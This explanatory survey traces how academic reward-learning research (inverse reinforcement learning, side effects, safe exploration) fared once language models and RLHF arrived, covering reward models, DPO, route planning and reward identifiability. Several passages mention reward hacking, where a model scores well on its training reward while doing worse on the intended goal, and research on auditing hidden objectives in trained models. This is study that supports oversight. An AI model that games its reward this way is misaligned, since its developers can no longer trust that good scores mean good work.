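# What happened to academic reward learning and safe reinforcement learning after 2022

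## Four research programmes built around reward, and the arrival of language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Textbook reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, like the score in a game. Academic research on AI safety studied what happens when nobody can write down the right reward, or when the agent does damage while earning a high one. Between 2016 and 2022 much of that research belonged to four programmes: inferring a reward from what people do, assisting a person whose goals the machine cannot observe, avoiding collateral damage, and learning without accidents. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and attention moved to systems that had learned mostly by predicting text.

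### A robot that fetches coffee

All four programmes usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a household robot that brings its owner coffee, an MDP has a set of states (where the robot stands, whether it holds a cup, whether the vase in the hallway is whole) and a set of actions (step, pick up, put down). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome. In this example, the designer awards 10 for a delivered coffee and subtracts 1 for every step. Many MDPs also discount later rewards, but this example does not.

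A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. Suppose the robot has two policies. One squeezes past the vase in four steps, and the other goes round through the dining room in six. By the designer's numbers, the short way earns a total reward of 6 and the long way 4. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language-model training, writes J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average and J* for the most that any policy can earn. Regret is the difference, J* − J(π), so the short way has a regret of 0 and the long way 2.

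The owner may value the outcomes differently. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on half its trips by the short way, and the owner would put the loss at 10. To the owner, the short way is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 on average and the long way still 4, so the short way now carries a regret of 3. A robot that learns the designer's reward perfectly will still take the short way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, formalises this gap by giving each environment a reward function that the agent observes and a second, hidden function that the researchers use to judge the agent.

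### The four problems

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A robot that sees its owner walk to the coffee machine every morning, for example, works out which reward function would explain the habit. To do this, it needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, for instance that people act more or less optimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach it. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the person would not have wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a designer can penalise breaking a vase but can hardly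 list everything else the robot should not break. Safe exploration concerns avoiding harm while an agent learns by trial and error. The same paper gives the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

University groups had two good reasons to pick these problems. The first was that researchers could describe each one exactly, as a missing or faulty piece of an MDP, and prove theorems about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked at Berkeley, where their co-author Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in the same year. They proved that their two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The number of hidden states in that problem equals the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. The second reason was that researchers could start experiments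 right away. Amodei and colleagues, who came from Google Brain and OpenAI as well as Stanford and Berkeley, described the problems on their list as "ready for experimentation today".

The other reason was that the experiments were small. Every environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, where the agent has four possible moves and at most 100 steps before a restart. In the side effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks its way. The hidden function subtracts another 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because the agent cannot undo those pushes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a slightly richer benchmark, Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot steers across a flat plane to a goal while avoiding unsafe areas.

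Leike and colleagues argued that simple grids keep confounding factors out of an experiment, and that an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to behave well where lives depend on it. But success on the board is weak evidence that an algorithm will behave well in the real world, and they noted that each hidden function was fitted to its own environment and might not generalise to others.

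### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the large pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

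Those later stages are called post-training, and for some years the central one was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that others copied. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
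2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs from the models for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that gives any output a score, to predict which output a person would prefer. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability.
3. The researchers used reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts, to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty normally keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

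The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Safety researchers had proposed something close to this earlier. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested learning what the user wants from feedback, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They hoped this would be a "one-stop solution" to a whole class of safety problems, including side effects and interference with off-switches. A good enough reward model would have learned from people that breaking vases is bad, for example, so no separate theory of side effects would be needed. The proposal was therefore related to some of the older programmes but also competed with them.

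A newer stage drops the learned reward model wherever an automatic check exists. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which might compare the model's answer to a sum with the known answer or run unit tests on its code. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its reasoning model R1. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for training), about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That share has grown quickly since then. A statistics review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), says much of the focus in language-model development has moved from pretraining to post-training.

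### Why ChatGPT unsettled the older programmes

In its launch announcement for ChatGPT, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". This was an awkward success for people who had spent years on reward learning. One method from their literature was now used in a product for the general public, but it was much less clear what would become of the rest of their work.

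Part of the trouble was that a reward function explained less about a language model, which was formed mainly by text. The agents in the older experiments typically started with a random policy and learned what they could do from reward. A language model can already write essays and computer code when it reaches the reinforcement-learning stage. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where a petaflop/s-day is a thousand million million operations a second for a day. The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60, which is under 2% of that. Computing time is a crude proxy for influence on behaviour, and the RLHF run plainly changed a great deal. Lambert argues that light post-training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, though he thinks this describes the heavier training of recent frontier models less well.

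The state space was a second difficulty, although the common claim that language models have none is too strong. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, formulate text generation as an MDP and specify every component, including the states, except the reward function.

| Part of the MDP | Coffee robot | Language model, after Sun and van der Schaar |
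|---|---|---|
| State | Position, cup, vase | The text so far |
| Action | Step, pick up, put down | The next token |
| Transition | Uncertain: the vase may fall | Certain: append the token to the text |
| Reward | Written by the designer | Missing; developers must build it from data |

Lambert describes ordinary RLHF more starkly: "No state transitions exist." The model receives a prompt, produces one completion and gets one score, and the episode ends. The two descriptions are compatible, because one treats each token as an action and the other treats the whole answer as a single action. But neither contains a variable for the vase. The state includes only the text, not the things the text describes, so a researcher who wants to measure how far an action has changed the world has no list of objects to compare. The formal setup changed again when developers began to train models as agents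 that use software over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes preference training as a "degenerate" MDP with a single step, and agent training as a long decision process in which the model sees only part of the state.

The size of language models also limited what academics could do with them. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked language researchers in universities and companies how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen respondents, 6.6% of the total, had 85.6% of the chips, while 87.8% of respondents had access to only 9.7%. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. One popular card in that survey, the RTX 3090, performs about 70 trillion operations a second. GPT-3 is far too large for the memory of four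 such cards, but even if it fitted, they would need seven months at full speed for InstructGPT's RLHF run and about 36 years for GPT-3's pretraining. Most of the academics used their chips to run models, adjust existing ones or train small ones. Only 17% reported any pretraining experiments with models of under a billion parameters. A university group could therefore study language models and retrain modest ones, but it could rarely make one or repeat a company's work at full scale.

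In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues also showed some open impatience with the old style of work. They called earlier alignment research "rather abstract" and gave "small synthetic domains" as one example, citing *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Jan Leike was an author of both papers. Ouyang and colleagues argued that researchers learn quickly what helps and what does not by working on deployed systems. They conceded that such work does not directly address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. The abstract programmes were partly aimed at those problems, and ChatGPT did nothing to solve them.

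### Method, question or word

After a change like this, researchers may apply an idea's mathematics to the new systems, study the same problem by other means, or keep only the term.

The ship's log shows the difference between keeping a method, keeping a question and keeping only a word. Sailors used to measure speed by throwing a wooden board, called the log, off the stern on a line knotted at regular intervals, and counting the knots that ran out. A crew that still does this has kept the method. The pitometer log, patented in 1899, keeps the question but not the method, because it also measures a ship's speed through the water but does so from water pressure. A web server's log file, which got its name by way of the ship's logbook, keeps only the word, because it records events on a computer and doesn't measure speed.

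An idea can have a different grade in each field, and the grade doesn't measure merit, since a good question may outlive a poor method. Names are an unreliable guide to the grade. A paper with "safe exploration" in its title keeps the method only if its mathematics has states, actions and some harm that the agent must avoid while it is still learning. It keeps the question if it addresses the same accidents in another way, such as having a human approve each command. It keeps only the word if "exploration" just means sampling more varied answers and no accident is possible.

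## Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward models of language models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an MDP with no reward function and a set of demonstrations, which are records of the states and actions somebody went through while doing the task well. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes IRL as looking for a reward function and a policy together. The demonstrations must be optimal under the reward, and the policy must maximise it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its usual form in machine learning in 2000.

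Taken literally, the definition fits people poorly because they make mistakes. A commuter who takes one wrong turn has not behaved optimally under any sensible reward. Demonstrations alone also never identify a single reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for mistakes by treating good behaviour as likely but not certain.

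### From routes to comparisons

Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and r(ξ) for its total reward. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a person follows ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(r(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r) over every trajectory the person could have followed. There is a reason for the exponential. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, recall that this formula is the exact solution for a policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The formula holds in this simple form when actions have certain results, as they do on a road map or in a text.

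Suppose the coffee robot's owner can walk to the kitchen by three routes, worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. The exponentials of these values are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she should take the routes on 67%, 24% and 9% of mornings. The robot sees only which routes she takes, and it infers their values by adjusting its reward function until the walks it observed are as probable as possible. Each adjustment raises the reward of the routes she took and lowers the reward of the routes the current reward function predicts she would take. The fitting stops when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

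Now suppose that nobody watches her walk. Someone shows her the first two routes and asks which she prefers. If she chooses with the same exponential weights, then

P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

With rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to train reward models for language models. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, while a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Both formulas assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. People's actual choices depart from this assumption, sometimes systematically.

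Moving from walks to comparisons also makes the computation far easier, because a sum of two terms replaces Z. For demonstrations, Z has to cover everything the person might have done, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers. Swamy and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes. Most IRL algorithms have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem at every step of the fitting, according to Barnes and colleagues.

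### Is RLHF a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

Sun and van der Schaar write that RLHF "can be viewed" as IRL, because it infers an objective from human feedback. The derivation above supports them, since the probability model is the same and only the set of options differs. History supports them too, because some roboticists were already treating comparisons as another kind of evidence about the reward in IRL before RLHF was applied to large language models. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley showed people pairs of simulated driving manoeuvres and fitted a reward to their choices with the same exponential formula. They used comparisons because a person can often judge a difficult manoeuvre without being able to perform it.

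But comparisons differ from demonstrations, because a demonstrator shows what they would do, while a rater chooses between two things that somebody else did and might be unable to do either. Wulfmeier and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that learn from demonstrations and methods that learn from paired preferences. Even Sun and van der Schaar, in a table of problem settings, list inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based reinforcement learning in separate rows and put RLHF in the preference-based row.

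Another difference is that classical IRL gives each state or step its own reward, while most reward models for language give one score to a whole answer. Much of the difficulty in classical IRL is explaining a small loss now by a gain later. If the owner walks away from the coffee machine, for example, the robot has to work out that she is fetching a cup. With one score per answer, there is no sequence of decisions to explain, so very little of the inverse problem remains.

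Industrial RLHF also has its own predecessors. OpenAI's InstructGPT built on earlier work on summarisation, which in turn built on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In that work, people compared one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues mentioned IRL as an option for tasks that people can demonstrate and offered comparisons for the rest. They said their closest predecessor was work by Riad Akrour and colleagues on learning from people's rankings of an agent's behaviour.

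The shared formula doesn't settle whether RLHF came from IRL, because it originated in neither. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a statistical method for paired comparisons, and economists have long used similar formulas for choices among several options. RLHF probably grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which developed alongside IRL and borrowed from the same statistics. It kept IRL's aim of inferring a reward from human behavior and its model of human choice, but not the demonstrations or the planning. The 2017 system was closer to IRL than its successors are, since it gave each step of a clip its own reward and added them up.

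### Learning rewards from written answers

Developers of language models do have demonstrations, namely the answers that contractors write for the model to imitate. This imitation stage is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning and know its weakness well. The model trains on text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and one mistake can lead to a situation the training data never covered. In the standard result, given by Sun and van der Schaar, a cloned policy that errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's states can make mistakes that grow as T²ε over T steps. They grow only as Tε if the learner can practise and have an expert correct it in the states it reaches. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the worst case is 10 mistakes without this correction and 0.1 with it.

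IRL can use the same answers differently. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes its objective as that of supervised fine-tuning, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward model. This rules out policies that match the examples without consistently optimizing any one reward.

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the broadest test of this idea. They fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a PaLM 2 model, on summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Their main method rewrites an IRL algorithm called IQ-Learn as ordinary imitation plus a penalty, which ties the probability of each token to an estimate of how the rest of the text will go. A weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty, and at λ = 0 the method is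 ordinary imitation.

In translation, the offline setting that did best on the development data raised the test score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 32.3 to 34.6. For the T5 models, quality improved only slightly, but the answers varied more from one sample to the next. This variety could help a later RLHF stage, where people need different answers to compare, although Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test this.

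Wulfmeier and colleagues also examined the recovered rewards. The true reward behind a human-written summary is unknown, so they measured how closely the recovered reward's ranking of answers matched the ranking by the usual quality scores. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one set of summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics, where the quality score depends only on the final number. For plain imitation, the correlations were all close to zero. The method's figures come from a version that also trained on some of the model's own answers, which were poor at first and provided a contrast with the human ones. They found that the method needed this contrast for consistent correlations across all the tasks. It therefore extracted some information about quality without any human ratings, but extracted the least in mathematics, where a simple automatic check was available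 anyway.

IRL's theoretical advantage was harder to realise in text. A robot can learn from practice how to recover from a mistake, but a language model can only append tokens, so it never returns to the state before its mistake. Wulfmeier and colleagues isolated this effect in a toy problem. Practice on its own behaviour raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% when it could go back after a wrong move, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't. Practice also slows training. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1,031 milliseconds with plain imitation and 1,355 with IQ-Learn, and generating new text for practice added another 1,823.

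Wulfmeier and colleagues had more trouble with an older technique, generative adversarial imitation learning. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish human text from the model's text, and uses the discriminator's output as the reward. Negative rewards could teach the model to stop writing immediately, while positive rewards often led it to write to the maximum length. The researchers got the method to work on T5 by starting from a model already trained by imitation, but found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

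Sun and van der Schaar show that this adversarial method and supervised fine-tuning both bring the distribution of the model's answers closer to that of the demonstrators' answers, but measure the distance in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for giving low probability to anything a demonstrator might write, so the model spreads its probability widely, whereas the adversarial method penalises it for writing what no demonstrator would, so it concentrates on typical answers. The adversarial method's discriminator also yields a reward model without any human comparisons.

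Other groups have used rewards learned from demonstrations for safety training. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that safety datasets contain too many common hazards and too few rare ones. They collected a balanced set of demonstrations covering seven categories of harm and used IRL to train a separate reward model for each category. During the subsequent reinforcement learning, they scaled the rewards by the difficulty of each task, which they judged partly from the text and partly from the gap between rewards. They report that the method beat every baseline on safety while the models stayed useful.

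*Aligning Human and AI Systems* (Zeng, 2025), from a doctoral project at the University of Minnesota, develops IRL algorithms with convergence guarantees, tests them on simulated robots, and then adapts them to train language models on written demonstrations. The adaptation needs little new theory, which is good evidence that IRL survives as a method in work on language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a way to learn from several imperfect demonstrators. In one test, a language model answers arithmetic questions with chains of one to five calls to software tools. Each of the paper's language-model experiments ran on a single GPU, so this kind of work does not require a company's computers.

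The label "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) can also be applied too loosely. Sun and van der Schaar's Prompt-OIRL takes records of which prompts led a language model to correct answers and trains a network to predict which prompt will work for a new question. This is useful, and it reuses data that others have already collected. But the records include whether each answer was correct, so the network does not have to infer anyone's goal from their behaviour, and the method does not meet the original definition of IRL.

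### Why reinforcement learning helps at all

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. It takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and defines the answer's reward as a multiple of the logarithm of that ratio. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula turns training into a classification problem.

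Swamy and colleagues asked why the longer procedure tends to work better when in theory it shouldn't. A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the comparisons that trained it, and new answers from the language model add none. They proved that under ideal conditions the two procedures end at the same policy. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and, most importantly, that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards.

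Then they ran the comparison on Pythia, a family of small open models, with the task of summarising online posts. They trained one version with DPO on human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst of each batch. Both versions used the same DPO procedure, so only the training data differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version that used the reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of human data grew.

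The experiments counted against several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second version barely improved it, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples make optimisation easier. The advantage also persisted when all the training summaries came from a single model, so it did not depend on giving the reward model more varied data.

The explanation that survived was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A footnote in the paper illustrates this with a maze. An observer needs only some examples of paths that reach the exit without passing through a wall to learn what counts as success, but must know which way to turn in every cell to learn the best policy directly. If training finds simple functions more easily than complicated ones, a reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same data, and reinforcement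 learning can then find the policy that the reward implies.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They also replaced human taste with a score for word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing the reference, and the reward model brought no improvement. These results are the best evidence in the paper because the rival explanations give no clear reason to expect them. However, the experiments covered only one task and small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis.

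Ng and Russell used this argument in 2000 to explain why a learner should infer a demonstrator's reward before trying to copy the behaviour, because the reward is often simpler. Whether or not RLHF developed from inverse reinforcement learning, that field offers the best current explanation of why RLHF works.

### Recovering the objective of a trained model

IRL can also treat the language model as the demonstrator. A company that trains a model with RLHF knows which reward model it used, but not necessarily what the language model learned to pursue, and outsiders usually know neither. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether IRL could recover a reward they had chosen. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. Then they searched for a reward function that scores non-toxic outputs above toxic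 ones by a clear margin, fitting a single linear layer on top of a frozen network.

The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards by using them to train new models. At the smaller size, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. At the larger size, both rewards lowered it only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

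This was an easy test of auditing because the researchers knew that toxicity was the objective and sorted their examples by toxicity before the search began. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective would not know how to sort the examples. The recovered reward for the larger model agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did, which suggests that it had learned about toxicity in general and not just about what the model had been trained to do. Several reward functions from the same run also performed about equally well, even though they gave different weight to punishing toxic text and rewarding harmless text.

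Later work from the same laboratory at Imperial College London focused on hard cases. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to examples that a recovered reward misjudges or scores almost equally, and reports better recovery than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of detoxification task. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) replaces the single recovered reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards, which narrows with more evidence. It also flags prompts so unlike the evidence that the inferred objective should not be trusted on them, which may help an auditor more than a small gain in accuracy would.

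*IR³* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training reward while doing worse on what that reward was meant to measure. The method reconstructs the objective as a separate network, then searches that network for features that reward the hack, so that developers can repair them. According to the paper, auditors have so far rarely used IRL on models trained with RLHF. The mathematics applies to language models, but nobody has yet shown that it finds an objective the investigators did not already suspect.

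### Route planning in Google Maps

In other fields, researchers still use IRL in its original form, sometimes with the help of language models. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, used a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and an evolutionary search to improve them until they explained a set of demonstrations. The tasks included controlling simulated robots and operating Android phones. A person can read the resulting reward function line by line, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

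Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to route planning in Google Maps, the largest application they know of. Route planning fits the definition of IRL well. The states are road segments, the actions are turns, and the demonstrations are trips that people made. The reward function has to capture how drivers weigh travel time against hills, bad surfaces and awkward junctions, a trade-off they seldom put into words. Markus Wulfmeier, one of Barnes's co-authors, later led the DeepMind study of language models.

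Barnes and colleagues modelled the worldwide road network as an MDP with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and held back another 10 million for validation. They split the world into regions, each with its own reward function, and compressed the road graph, which made training 2.7 times as fast. To reduce planning, their algorithm considers all routes only for the first few turns, with probabilities as in maximum-entropy IRL. Beyond that horizon, it assumes that the driver takes the best route. With a horizon of ten steps, the algorithm trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan carefully for the next few turns and roughly after that.

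Google also had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A route-planning policy must specify an action on every road for every possible destination, while a reward function needs only one number for each turn, whatever the destination. Google can compute and store these numbers in advance, then use a fast search algorithm to find the best route when someone asks for directions.

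The final system took 1.4 GPU-years to train. A route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly. The baseline used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, IRL raised the share of exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in selected cities, the relative gain was about 24%.

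The new algorithm accounts for little of this, since it beat the next-best IRL method by less than half a percent. A much larger part came from a reward function with up to 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for individual road segments. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, and the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the road, and the learned reward for that segment rose until the route planner used it too.

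## How well data determine a reward function

Google could check its learned rewards against the routes drivers took. But a reward function can reproduce every route and still differ from the drivers' own, because many reward functions lead to the same choices. A reward function is identifiable from a type of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely. If several reward functions would produce the same data, the true one is only partially identifiable, and collecting more of that data won't distinguish it from the others.

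Raters compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Suppose a reward model gives two poems written for one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to an arithmetic problem scores of 5 and 3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores being compared, so adding 100 to both poems' scores and subtracting 40 from both arithmetic scores changes none of its predictions.

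This ambiguity is harmless for training, since the language model does not choose its prompts and the best answer to each one stays the same. But it would mislead a developer who used the raw scores to find the prompts that the model handles worst. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes one remedy: fixing the reward of one reference answer, which makes the best-fitting reward function unique.

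More flexible reward models need more information to determine them. Some give each answer a variance as well as an average score. Doubling every average and every standard deviation in such a model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities, but that adding two anchors is enough. The anchors are the probabilities that an answer's quality exceeds each of two set thresholds.

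### When the ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about the reward function each common type of data leaves. For each type, it groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member is the true one. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every member of the group would serve it equally well.

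Potential shaping is the best-known harmless difference. Suppose the designer gives the coffee robot 3 extra points for entering the kitchen and takes 3 away for leaving it. On any trip that starts and ends outside the kitchen, the two cancel, so the best policy is the same as before. The deduction is essential. With only the bonus, the robot could walk in and out forever, paying 2 points in steps and earning 3 each time. In general, the designer assigns a potential Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

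R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for this robot. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. The constant added to every answer for one prompt is the simplest case, with the prompt as the starting state and the episode over after one answer.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policies. RLHF is an exception because it penalizes the policy for diverging from the original model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

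Whether comparisons reveal the scale of a reward function depends on whether people make mistakes. If a person chooses the better of two routes 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference in reward at 1, whereas the choices of someone who never errs reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues therefore find noisy comparisons more informative than perfect ones. This result requires errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, and real people's errors may not.

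When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of them is not enough to determine the best policy. The owner ranks a short trip with the vase intact (worth 6) above a long trip (4), and a long trip above a short trip that breaks the vase (−4). If half the short trips break the vase, they average 1, so the robot should take the long trip. If a short trip with a broken vase were worth 3 instead, the ranking would be the same, but short trips would average 4.5 and be the better choice. Apart from such rankings, most types of data determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy, provided that the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

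That proviso is serious. Suppose the robot has learned only that squeezing past the vase loses 5 points of reward on average. This fits a loss of 10 when the vase breaks and nothing otherwise, but it also fits a loss of 5 either way. If the owner moves the vase to a shelf, a robot with the first reward function takes the short way, while a robot with the second keeps going through the dining room for no reason. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward may imply any value at all for an action. The theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. It largely does not apply to a model that only appends tokens, because the outcome is certain, but it does apply to an agent operating software.

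### A distance between reward functions

Training a policy on a learned reward and watching how it behaves can mislead you about the reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. A bad reward can also look good. Suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to rank C above B, with A still first. The agent will choose A, as the user wants, until A becomes unavailable, and then it will choose C, the user's least preferred option.

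Comparing the two reward functions number by number is no better. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 greatly changes its values but not how it ranks behaviors. A function with tiny values is numerically almost identical to its negative, even though the two rank behaviors in opposite order. A useful distance measure must first remove differences that don't affect the ranking.

EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, does this in two steps. It replaces each reward function with a standard version,

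C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions and E for the average over them. Any potential that shaping adds to the first term disappears in the averages. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard versions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward, as long as the random draws adequately cover the transitions that the optimal policies make.

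Some of EPIC's random transitions are impossible, such as a jump from the kitchen straight to the attic. A learned reward function wasn't trained on these and may give them meaningless rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raised this problem and proposed DARD, which accounts for the environment's transition probabilities.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2024, turned the recipe into a family of distances:

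1. Replace each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by potential shaping or by how they divide a fixed average among an action's possible outcomes.
2. Divide by the size of the result, so that scale drops out.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two.

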